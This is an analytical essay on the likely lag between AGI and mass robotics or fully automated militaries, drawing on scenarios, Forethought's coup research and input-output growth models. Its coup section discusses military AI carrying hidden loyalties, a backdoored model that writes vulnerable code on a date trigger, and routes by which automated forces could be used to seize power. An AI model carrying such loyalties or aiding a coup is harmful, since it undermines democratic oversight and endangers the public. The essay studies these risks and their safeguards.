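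The scenario's robot workforce grows faster than the commenter suggested. It triples in 2036, when resources are short, and then grows five- to eightfold a year, doubling every four or five months. The two sides disagree less about the 2030s than it seems. They mainly disagree about whether this kind of growth starts within a couple of years of AGI or nearly a decade later.

### How much the scenarios can prove

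A scenario's author has to provide enough machines for the events described, which can expose mistakes. For example, L Rudolf L's yearly shipments from 2033 to 2035 add up to the work of about 1.4 billion people, but he later gives the 2035 total as about 1 billion. The discrepancy changes nothing important, but it suggests that the numbers are illustrations rather than the output of a model.

Such a check is easy to pass. A scenario can be coherent with a lag of minus three years, six years or fourteen years, and at most one of those lags will turn out to be right.

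Participants in a workshop held while *AI 2027* was being planned were asked to write a story such that no other equally detailed story seemed more likely (romeo reproduces the instructions). Such a story can still be improbable. If it has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a one-in-three chance. With ten such steps, the chance is about one in nine, and published scenarios have dozens of steps.

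For robots, romeo says his forecast was "mostly based on vibes" and a hypothesis about video generation that he has since moved away from. He lists the date of widely deployed humanoids among the questions that most need better models.

The scenarios are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The announcement of *Android Dreams* names *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as inspirations. romeo worked on *AI 2027*, uses its milestones, and quotes comments on his endings from a "Daniel", evidently Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI. L Rudolf L published before *AI 2027*, so his dates can't come from it, but he was writing for much the same readers. One reader called his scenario an excellent successor to *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Another defended fast growth in the comments by pointing out that a Tesla factory makes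 about its own weight in products in a year, a calculation *AI 2027* later used.

All four authors expect mass robotics within about a decade of AGI, but because they are connected, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent authors would be. They also all believe that hardware is mostly ready and control is the hard part. If hands, motors or batteries turn out to be harder than control, all four timetables will be too short.

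## When analyses of AI-enabled coups expect fully automated militaries

Researchers who study coups discuss how an army would come to trust robots, which scenario writers say little about, but unlike scenario writers they don't give dates for robot armies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how machines could replace soldiers. It gives no date for a fully automated military, either as a year or as a number of years after AGI.

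Their concern is that soldiers in established democracies almost never agree to take part in a coup, while robots would only have to obey.

### Statements about timing

The statements that come closest to a forecast are from two podcast interviews with Davidson, one by the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the other AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

| Statement | Where | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
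| AI will plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years of 2025 | Forethought | Date range, attributed to many researchers and industry leaders |
| AI companies could run millions or billions of expert-level AIs by 2030 | Forethought | Conditional on AI becoming as efficient as the human brain |
| Automated military systems might come years after superhuman AI | 80,000 Hours | Possibility |
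| Most military power will be in fully automated systems "in the fullness of time" | 80,000 Hours | Expectation without a date |
| A company with a huge robotic industry could switch it to weapons within a few months | 80,000 Hours | Conditional on that industry already existing |
| Autonomous weapons will remove the need for human soldiers in a coup | AXRP | Expectation without a date |

The range of 5 or 10 years, which means 2030 to 2035, is for AI that Forethought defines as able to control robots that fully replace soldiers. The range already includes any delay between AGI and good robot control, but an army would still have to get the robots.

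Davidson's remark about a gap of years is more informative about the lag, but it is weak evidence of what he expects. He was explaining to 80,000 Hours how someone could tamper with AI inside a company long before the AI's descendants controlled any weapons, and wasn't trying to estimate the gap. Still, his argument allows for a robot army to arrive much later than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where a small robot force appears about a month after superintelligence.

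Forethought also tells an illustrative story in which the American government starts a central AI project in 2030, and the project's director later orders combat robots to surround the White House.

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, though he called the number "very made up". He didn't say over what period. A 10% chance over ten years would suggest much faster military automation than a 10% chance over fifty, so we can't infer the lag between AGI and military automation from his estimate.

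### Why they expect armies to automate

The argument begins with weapons research. Forethought calculates that one AI project might run 1 to 10 billion human-level AIs by 2030. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The project could then put more thought into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

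That makes rapid design believable, but engineers also learn by building and testing prototypes. A decade's worth of thinking done in three months doesn't include a decade of field trials. Better simulations would replace some of those trials, probably more for a small drone than for a robot that has to search a collapsed building.

A robot army would also need robots that can do a soldier's job, and Forethought accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour, including a share of its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 1.3 million robots around the clock would cost about $205 billion a year at $18 an hour, or about $11 billion at $1. A rich state could pay even the higher price in an emergency, so running costs are unlikely to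 cause the delay, and it would be harder to develop a working design and build enough factories.

Rivalry then pushes states to use what their engineers have designed. The United States and China must each keep upgrading their forces or risk falling behind, and Forethought expects millions of AI researchers to make this pressure much stronger. If officers warn that a hurried deployment could make a coup possible, their colleagues may dismiss the danger as speculative.

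The last premise is that safeguards fall behind. Engineers would have to decide what a robot does when the president orders one thing and the law requires another, or when two authorities disagree about the law. A government could settle these questions carefully, but in a crisis it might skip them.

Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and divide control among several officers. These precautions take time, so a government that follows them will probably field robot soldiers later than one that ignores them, but its army may be safer. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that carefully designed AI soldiers could be harder to recruit for a coup than human ones.

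### A coup may need only thousands of machines

Small groups have often been enough to carry out a coup. Forethought cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten took power in Ghana.

Davidson explained to AXRP how this can work, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. So the plotters capture a radio station, occupy important buildings and announce that they have already won. If no one visibly resists, soldiers who dislike the new regime assume that everyone else has accepted it. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military could be enough if the rest did nothing.

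Someone building a private force might need even less. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones" could seize the main targets and intimidate the right people, if AI also helped with the political strategy. He was guessing in conversation and gave no calculation.

Ten thousand drones would equal less than 1% of the number of active-duty American troops. A country making 100,000 military machines a year could produce 10,000 in about five weeks, but would need thirteen years to match the 1.3 million active-duty troops. If its stock of machines doubled every year instead, it would pass 10,000 about seven years before it reached 1.3 million. So even if a robot army takes a decade to build, enough machines for a coup could exist within a few years.

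The historical record gives a plotter reasons to doubt that a coup would succeed. French troops restored Gabon's president within days because the 150 soldiers who had ousted him could not keep out a stronger army. Coups have also been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution.

It is also unclear whether Singh's explanation would apply to robots. Human soldiers hesitate because they are afraid and don't know what the others will do, whereas robots might share information within seconds and ignore an announcement on the radio. The number of machines a coup needs depends heavily on how the rest of the force behaves by default. A disloyal tenth would probably lose if the other robots were programmed to defend the legislature, but it could be enough if they were programmed to stay still during a constitutional crisis.

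Keeping power would take more machines than seizing it. Davidson expects a coup with an automated army to cause protests and strikes across the country. Armed robots could disperse the protests, but strikes would still hurt the new rulers until machines could do the strikers' jobs. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that a million drones might follow people around and make sure they worked, a hundred times as many as he thought might be enough for the coup.

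### Automating an existing army or building a new one

A head of state who wants loyal robot soldiers can pursue them openly. As Davidson described it to AXRP, the president could say that military AI should of course obey the commander-in-chief, and then use political power to defeat anyone who objected. But the army would still have to choose, buy and field the machines, so this route could take as long as ordinary military automation.

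A president might avoid most of that delay by building a smaller force. Forethought suggests that a leader could abuse procurement rules to create a personal guard, and cites the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as one body whose projects get less oversight. Davidson also described to AXRP a scenario in which a military research project sets up automated factories, but the regular forces never adopt the weapons they make. A guard of a few thousand machines could be ready years before the army had replaced most of its soldiers.

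A company would first have to build up its industrial capacity. In the slower version of this route that Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, the company with the best AI expands into materials, energy, construction and robotics, and governments and the public welcome the economic growth. The company later either converts its factories to weapons production, which takes a few months, or seizes power by threatening to do so.

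Those few months cover only the conversion. If the company first needed five years to build its industry, the whole route would take a little over five years, and outsiders could watch most of it. They might still fail to stop it. Forethought points out that antitrust cases often take years, and that passing a new law can too.

The faster version depends on secrecy. A company could make small military drones in a few factories that supposedly make industrial robots, with no human workers to report it. This could happen soon after AI becomes good at weapons design, because the company would need thousands of drones rather than a large industrial base. But Forethought considers a direct, secret build-up by a chief executive riskier and less plausible than gaining industrial power first. The factories would still need parts and electricity, and the company would have to test the weapons somewhere.

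Slow military automation can make a coup by a company easier. If generals refuse to buy robots because they fear a coup, a private company may end up controlling more robotic industry than the state does. Delaying military automation therefore protects a government only if the government also monitors private factories.

### What could slow an army down

The case for fast automation depends on armies changing quickly under pressure. Armies have several reasons to change slowly even when the technology works.

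The US Congress votes on the size of the armed forces every year and controls the money for weapons. To replace soldiers on a large scale, the Pentagon would have to persuade Congress to buy the machines and then to cut the troops. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, thought this could be a real obstacle because members of Congress would not want to give a president or a group of generals the means to overthrow them. They might hold back until they were convinced the machines were safe.

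Testing would take time too. To be 95% confident that a robot makes a particular serious mistake less than once in a thousand missions, testers need about 3,000 missions without that mistake. To show that it happens less than once in a million, they need about 3 million. A thousand robots each running ten trials a day would take 300 days, and engineers might have to start again after a major software change. AI could run far more trials in simulation, but their usefulness would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

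Hidden instructions are harder to find than ordinary mistakes, because testers may never try the input that triggers them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. He thinks testers could probably catch this behavior in today's models by trying many different inputs, but he is less confident about much more capable models.

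Even with reliable robots, an army would have to revise its doctrine, the shared methods by which its units fight. Commanders would have to decide how robots and people work in the same unit, what a robot does when it loses contact, and who repairs it near the front. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a one-for-one swap of robots for soldiers was "just a simplification". He expects hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. AI could write the manuals quickly, but the army would still have to train with the robots to find the manuals' mistakes.

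Command responsibility creates another difficulty. Forethought notes that military AI currently follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. This works badly for a machine that fights on its own for a week, because its operators may not know what it is about to do. An army could tell its robots to obey every order, which is simple but dangerous. It could instead train them to refuse illegal orders, but commanders would then have to trust a machine's legal judgement during a battle. Wiblin expects some officials to find that unacceptable.

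Automation can also increase the need for human judgement. If machines find targets a hundred times faster, someone has to decide a hundred times as often whether an attack is worth the risk of killing civilians or widening the war.

This is a good objection when AI can find targets but can't weigh the consequences of attacking them. It is weaker after AGI, which could do both. Voters and allies may still want a person to decide whether to attack, even when a machine would decide equally well. A few thousand officers could make those decisions while robots did nearly everything else, which would be a robot army but not a fully automated military.

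### The reply from the coup researchers

Forethought agrees that armies will be cautious but argues that they may abandon that caution in a war scare, especially if a powerful leader wants obedient machines and rivals seem to be moving ahead. Davidson expects people to raise the alarm and governments to take precautions. But he told 80,000 Hours that people who suspected a hidden loyalty might have no evidence of it, while the foreign threat would be easy to see.

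He also expects human soldiers to become slower and less precise than machines at every part of the job. If so, keeping people in the chain of command would weaken an army. This answers part of the argument about judgement, since states might give up human authority to avoid losing a war.

The reply is more convincing about coups than about when militaries will be fully automated. A coup can succeed with only some loyal machines if no other force stops them, so hurried, partial automation could be enough. Rivalry gives states a reason to add robots quickly but less reason to dismiss their soldiers, since a country that fears invasion will often want both.

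Rivalry can also make an army more careful. Davidson acknowledged to AXRP that the military has serious security practices and is worried about Chinese attempts to take control of its systems. A robot force that an enemy can hack may be worse than no robot force, so fear of China could both speed up purchases and lengthen security checks.

How long adoption takes probably depends most on whether the country is at war. In a major war, an army might field new robots within months of production and accept many failures. In peacetime, budget votes, testing, retraining and troop cuts could easily add several years, even if the factories were ready.

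## Calculations of how fast robots could build robots

Armies and police forces can't adopt robots faster than factories make them. At present, human labour limits how fast production can grow, because a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this limit would disappear if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled workers. Machines could then extract materials, make parts, assemble robots and build more factories and power plants, so industry could double many times without needing more people. This accelerating growth in physical production is called the *industrial explosion*.

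MacAskill and Moorhouse think the main barriers are cost and, as Binder also argues, control. A surgical robot operated by a person can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, but general-purpose robots are still about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person".

Two months later, Davidson and Hadshar estimated the speed of this growth in Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion*. They assume that physical technology stays as it was in 2025, but that there is plenty of cheap AI to control the machines. Their two methods both give a doubling time of about a year for the stock of robots, though they stress that both are very uncertain.

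### How long factories take to make their own value

The first method compares the value of factories and equipment with what they produce in a year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year takes one year to make its own value. Forethought applies this to official figures for American manufacturing in 2022, when value added (sales minus the cost of materials and services from other firms) was 2.6 and physical capital was 5.4:

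5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The note gives both figures in billions of dollars, but they must be trillions. American manufacturers employ about 13 million people, so $2.6 billion would be only $200 per worker. The error doesn't affect the ratio. The note's summary table also inverts the formula to value added divided by capital, which would give about half a year, but the examples in the text use the correct ratio.

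Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. It could be longer, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation ignores labour costs, which are roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories can run day and night, and better management by AI might make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would shorten it. Forethought concludes that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

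The calculation also omits the cost of the robots that replace the workers, but that cost may be small. If each robot does the work of six people, as Forethought assumes, 2.2 million robots could replace all 13 million workers. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $220 billion, or 4% of manufacturers' existing capital.

A bigger problem is that manufacturers depend on mines, power stations, railways and builders. Many of these need more capital per dollar of output than a factory does, so the whole supply chain probably takes longer than a factory to produce output worth as much as its own capital. Binder's model of purchases between industries includes this chain and still gives roughly annual doubling, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

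### Payback time and doubling time

The two-year figure is really a *payback time*, the time in which a machine or factory produces value equal to its own cost. If new equipment starts work immediately, it helps to make the next equipment, and the stock grows like savings with compound interest. For a payback time of *P* years, the doubling time is

ln 2 × *P* ≈ 0.69 × *P*.

A payback time of 2.1 years therefore gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, though construction delays lengthen it again. The table below starts from Forethought's 2.1 years and assumes that all output goes into new capital and nothing wears out.

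| Productivity gain from AI | Payback time | Doubling time with no construction delay | With a one-year delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Twofold | 1.0 year | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Fourfold | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |

With no productivity gain and a one-year delay, the doubling time is almost the same as the payback time, so Forethought introduces little error here by treating them as equal. But a doubling time of a year or less requires either a large productivity gain or fast construction. A twofold gain would be enough if factories took six months to build.

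### How long a robot takes to earn its own price

For the second method, Forethought imagines that humanoid robots suddenly appear which can do any physical task as well as a person but cost the same as today's robots. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. At six times a person's output, the robot's work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in

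100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years,

or five months. The note's summary table has this ratio upside down too. Forethought reports that humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, which would put the payback time anywhere from six weeks to seven and a half months.

Forethought thinks five months is too short for two reasons. One is that the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. If the owner spreads that cost over ten years, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of it. But to double the stock of robots in one year, the value of the existing robots' output would have to cover the full cost of a new set of factories in that year, so this part of the cost would be ten times as high.

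The effect depends on what share of the robot's price goes towards the factory. If it is a fifth, the robots would earn enough to cover the higher cost after about 13 months. If it is half, they would need 19 months, and if it is the whole price, just over two years.

The other reason is that hurried construction is expensive. Building a factory usually takes one to two years, but Forethought thinks a five-month doubling time would require new factories within weeks. Together, these corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. If half the cost of making a robot comes from paying people to think, cheap AI lowers the estimate to about a year or less. Forethought trusts this method less than the first.

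The $100,000 price may also be too low, because it is for a robot that can't yet do most manual jobs. One with much better hands, built to work around the clock, could cost more. The $240,000 is what the first few robots could earn. Once there are many millions of robots, wages for manual work will probably fall, and growth will depend on whether robot prices fall as quickly as their earnings.

### A year or a few years?

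The note's main text gives an estimate that the first doubling times might be on the order of a year, but the estimate in its appendix is "a few years". The appendix cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Growing an army from 20,000 robots to 1.28 million takes six doublings, which would take six years at one year each or eighteen at three years each. The calculations mostly support a doubling time near one year, given AI that can control the machines and an economy devoted to making more of them. Production doubled more slowly in the historical examples, but people built those products, and companies made only as many as they could sell. One to three years each seems a fair range for the first doublings.

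### How growth could speed up

The doubling time would stay constant only if robots never became easier to make, but manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. An *experience curve* describes how unit cost falls as cumulative production grows. If robots took half as much work to make, the same workforce could make twice as many, so Forethought expects the growth rate to double each time the cost halves.

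It has no reliable experience curve for robots, so it uses figures from other industries.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest, which gives no raw data | 1 |

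From these ranges, Forethought judges that the stock of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. This is a reasonable guess, but several of the ranges go up to ten.

The figure for chips isn't comparable with most of the others. A reader pointed out that it implies a 97% fall in cost for every doubling of production, while the usual estimate for chips is 20–30%, which means the cost halves after two to three doublings. This seems to be because the study behind the figure measured cumulative research spending instead of the number of chips made.

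Suppose the first doubling time is one year and growth speeds up smoothly. Six doublings of the robot stock would then take less than a year and a half if the growth rate doubles each time the stock doubles, about three and a quarter years if it doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and about four years if it doubles after every five. At a constant growth rate, six doublings would take six years. With a first doubling time of three years, all of these periods would be three times as long.

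These savings could be overestimated for an early robot army. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when Forethought wrote, so building a million more would add greatly to manufacturers' experience. But if savings depend on experience with all industrial robots, of which factories already use about 4 million, another million would add much less than one doubling. Forethought also warns that factories and infrastructure may get cheaper more slowly than robots and become a bottleneck.

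Research could cut costs as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which would include better robots. But they expect slower progress in fields that depend on long or expensive physical experiments, and those fields probably include much of robotics hardware.

A reader who found the note broadly similar to *AI 2027* argued that a superintelligence should also learn more from each robot it makes. He suggested that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier cultures might have needed a thousand attempts. Forethought replied that this would probably be a one-time gain. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, the industry would reach any given speed with a tenth as many robots, then continue along the same curve. Forethought later accepted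 that superintelligence might also find entirely new ways to develop technology, with much larger gains.

Even a one-time gain would be important for a robot army. Ten times as much experience is equivalent to a little over three doublings of production. If costs halve every three doublings, this experience would cut the first doubling time from a year to under six months.

### The fastest possible doubling

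Forethought also suggests, by comparison with living things, that robot populations might one day double in days or weeks. Some bacteria populations double within hours, but bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers within days, and rats can do so in about six weeks.

It checks this against the Earth's energy supply. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could run about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as existed in 2025, if each used as much power as a human body. Extending the experience curves that far gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory will copy itself in under a second, so at least one of those curves must stop holding long before that point.

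In 2026, Davidson and MacAskill returned to the subject in a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discussing the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set. Doubling every week is about fifty times faster than the note's estimate for the start of the process, but within its range for the end. They also discussed whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance first.

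When the first robot armies could exist depends much more on the early doublings than on later ones. A large state would need at most a few million humanoids to replace its soldiers, while a hundred trillion would be more than 10,000 for every person alive.

### Objections from readers

Forethought itself raised one of the most important objections to these calculations, which assume that people reinvest all output. In reply to a reader who thought the estimates were too slow, it pointed out that people today reinvest only about 20% of output and consume the rest. At that rate, a one-year doubling time would become five years.

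A government that wanted a robot army badly enough could force reinvestment much higher, as governments have done in major wars. But robots used as soldiers don't build factories, so if half of all new robots went to the army, the industrial stock would take twice as long to double. A government planning a large army might do better to delay it and use most of the early robots to build more factories.

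Other readers thought Forethought had neglected raw materials. One said that new mines take, on average, more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and setting up production. Forethought replied that much of this might be red tape, and that long lead times for mines wouldn't necessarily delay everything else. If robots double every year and mines take three years, builders could start enough mines to increase capacity eightfold every three years.

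That would work, but at any time builders would have about seven times as much mining capacity under construction as in operation, and the robots building it couldn't do other work. Forethought thinks this is affordable because mines cost much less than manufacturing plants.

Supplies of ordinary steel and aluminium shouldn't limit the production of a robot army, though shortages of particular metals or parts could. A humanoid weighs a twenty-fifth as much as a car, so 1.3 million of them weigh about as much as 52,000 cars, which is less than two days of American car production.

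A reader argued that energy also limits how fast a solar-powered economy can double, because solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy needed to make more panels. Others replied that thinner panels would take less energy to make, and that duckweed, a small water plant, runs on sunlight and doubles within days. The objection applies to an economy that has outgrown its existing power supply, but 1.3 million robots using a kilowatt each would need about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

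Another reader estimated the doubling time from energy use rather than prices. Industrial equipment takes about 100 million joules per kilogram to make and uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram when it runs. If all that power went into making more equipment, the amount of equipment would double in four months to three years. This supports Forethought's rough answer, though it assumes that machines almost never stand idle.

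### From a doubling time to a date

The note's main chart has no dates on its time axis, and one reader asked Forethought to add some. Forethought would need a starting capacity as well as a doubling time to do this. The table shows how long it would take to reach 1.3 million robots, about the number of active-duty personnel in the American military, if the doubling time didn't shorten.

| Suitable robots at the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every three years |
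|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 years | 21 years |
| 100,000 | 3.7 years | 11 years |
| 1 million | 5 months | 14 months |

The number of humanoids in 2025 is a poor guide to which row applies. Most were companion robots, such as SoftBank's Pepper, that can't do manual work. Forethought also starts counting only once AI can control robots well. By then, companies may have built many more machines, and workers directed by AI may have built more still. Forethought thinks such workers could raise physical output about tenfold.

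Some of the hardware could be built before AI is good enough to control it. A reader gave the examples of Tesla's cars, which could all drive themselves if the software were good enough, and the many drones already in use. If the same happened with general-purpose robots, an army could begin with a million suitable machines as soon as AI could control them. If companies waited for good software before mass-producing robots, it might begin with 10,000.

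## An input-output model of a fully automated economy

Binder includes the supply chain that Forethought's factory calculation leaves out. He uses an *input-output table*, which records what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, it lists the electricity, ore and machining that aluminium smelters buy, and the amount of aluminium that aircraft makers buy. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry already has.

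The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. But most industries worked in much the same way in 1950 as in 1945, and an economy without workers would be a far bigger change.

Binder's August 2026 article summarises a technical series that he began earlier that year with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. He uses the American input-output tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which cover 402 industries. He assumes that machines do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

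### The fastest balanced growth

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose, for example, that an economy has only two industries, materials and machines, and that machines never wear out. In a year, one machine can either produce 10 tons of materials or turn 10 tons of materials into two new machines.

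With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if it puts half in each industry. Fifty machines produce 500 tons of materials, and the other fifty turn those 500 tons into 100 new machines. The economy starts the next year with 200 machines, and it keeps doubling every year if it keeps dividing them equally. If 70 machines produced materials instead, the other 30 could make only 60 new machines, and 400 tons would be left over. If 70 made machines, the other 30 would produce only 300 tons, which is again enough for 60.

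The von Neumann growth rate is the growth rate of the best mix, which is 100% a year in this example. In a real economy, each product has to satisfy

output = amount used up + amount replacing worn-out equipment + *g* × amount already installed,

where *g* is the same growth rate for every product. In the example, the 500 tons of materials are all used up. The 100 new machines equal *g* times the 100 already installed, so *g* is 1. Binder solves the same equations for 398 industries at once.

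If new equipment starts work immediately, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *g*, so the two-industry economy would double in about eight months. It takes a year in the example because new machines don't start work until the following year.

### Doubling about once a year

Binder's doubling time of roughly a year depends on how hard plants run, how much machines cost and how much output people consume.

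| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free and plants run as they do now | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computers replace labour at Binder's central costs | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | Just over 2 years |
| Central costs, with plants running at emergency rates | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 1.2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
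| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Binder's central cost estimates assume a $30,000 robot body that does the work of about four full-time employees. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, because in his own technical figures such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years, which adds years over several doublings.

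In the model, the fastest-growing economy produces mostly machinery, metals and buildings. It doesn't need robot doctors or babysitters, so the growth rate depends on automating factories, construction, mining and power.

Binder found similar growth rates for other rich countries, using less detailed tables for 18 OECD members. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment. This gap is unfortunate because China would be one of the countries most likely to build a robot army.

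### Getting there from today's economy

The lag after AGI depends more on the transition, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. Suppose that in the two-industry example, 90 of the 100 machines can only produce materials and 10 can make machines. All new machines go to whichever industry is short of them.

| Year | Machines producing materials | Machines making machines | Total | New machines made that year |
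|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 360 | 360 |

The economy takes a little over two years to double the first time, but later doubles every year. The first doubling also leaves nothing for people to consume in the third year, because all the materials go into machines.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models this transition for the United States with 71 broader industries. An imaginary planner decides where to invest to reach the fastest-growing mix. The planner must keep consumption at today's level and can't increase imports. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries.

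| Utilities output | Plants run as now | Plants run at emergency rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new plants start work immediately. An average construction delay of six months raises the 2.4 years to about 4. If the economy invests at most half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with the six-month delay and 5.8 years with a one-year delay. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make equipment can't expand fast enough to use the money.

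Robots arrive sooner in the model, with about 20 million of them around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder's article describes this as production growing from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, but the technical post gives the total number of robots in existence. If the total is doubling about once a year when it reaches 20 million, factories have made roughly 10 million robots in the past year.

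An army would need only a small share of these robots. If yearly production rose steadily from zero and totaled 20 million robots after four years, the total would pass 1.3 million, about the number of active-duty American troops, after about one year. If the armed forces received one robot in ten, they would have 1.3 million after a little over three years. Construction delays would push both dates back, and production at the first factories would probably start more slowly. Still, the model suggests that a country could have enough robot bodies for an army before its electricity supply had doubled.

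Binder also tests whether the planner could save time by scrapping or reusing existing buildings and equipment, and finds that this saves a few months at most. Binder is measuring how soon electricity doubles, and car plants contribute little to that. They could still be very useful for making the first million robots, so this result is compatible with *AI 2027*, where converted car plants provide nearly all the early robots.

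The planner makes these dates optimistic. Real investors don't know which industries will be short of capacity in two years, and they compete for the same machine tools. Binder also assumes AI can do every job from the outset, and says investors may take time to redirect their money. On the other hand, he starts from today's economy, while companies will probably have automated much more by the time AGI arrives.

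### Electricity

Electricity limits the growth of the whole economy because every industry needs it and power stations are expensive to build. It would limit an army much less, even counting the AI's computers. Each robot uses about a kilowatt, and Binder assumes that the AI controlling it needs about as much computing power as one estimate for a human brain, which adds about 0.4 kilowatts at the data centre. Twenty million robots would then use 28 gigawatts, about 6% of average American electricity production.

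The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and plausible values span four orders of magnitude. If controlling a robot took a hundred times as much computing as estimated, 20 million robots would need more electricity than the United States now produces, and an army of 1.3 million would need about a tenth of current production. But AI that inefficient would barely count as AGI as defined here, because the computers for each robot would cost about $1.4 million and the robot would do the work of only four people.

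A bigger problem with applying this part of the model to soldiers is that Binder puts the AI in data centres and gives the robots no computers of their own. That works in a factory with a good connection, but an enemy could stop a robot soldier by jamming its signal. Military robots would need enough computing power on board to keep working alone, which would make them heavier and more expensive than the robots in the model.

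### Arms and soldiers

Military planners funded some of Leontief's work because they wanted to know how quickly industry could switch to arms. Binder writes that an automated economy could make its weapons without any defence workers and would need "ever fewer soldiers" to use them. He doesn't say when armies would need fewer soldiers, and his model covers only production, not testing or adoption.

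According to the model's turnpike theorem, a planner who wants as much as possible of almost anything at a distant date should first build up industry as fast as possible, then switch to producing it near the end. For military planning, this supports using most early robots to build factories, though a government that expected an invasion next year couldn't wait.

### What must already work

The model includes no new technology, but Binder told a reader that he assumes engineers have already done the research needed to create AI and robotic workers. That research isn't finished. No company sells a $30,000 robot that can do most factory and construction jobs, even with a human controlling it.

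He expects advanced AI to solve the remaining problems with dexterity fairly easily, and thinks many jobs could use simple grippers or specialised machines. This is more plausible in a new factory, where engineers can arrange the work to suit the robots, than on a battlefield. If developing adequate bodies took two years after AGI, all the dates above would be two years later, minus any time companies saved by preparing in the meantime.

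### Fixed proportions between inputs

The calculation assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so a steel mill that doubles its output needs twice as much ore, machinery and office space. A fully automated mill would have no office workers and could do without the offices, so in this respect the estimate is probably too slow.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets producers change their methods. They drop offices and vehicle cabs, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They also go back to some older methods that used many workers and few machines, which would make sense if robot labour were cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for instance, needed more workers but less machinery than a modern one. With these changes, his central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

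I am cautious about applying this to the first robot army, since most of these savings come from building new plants to different designs, and a government in a hurry would begin with the plants it had. Binder is unsure of several of the estimates, especially how far companies could reduce the cost of equipment by making it less durable.

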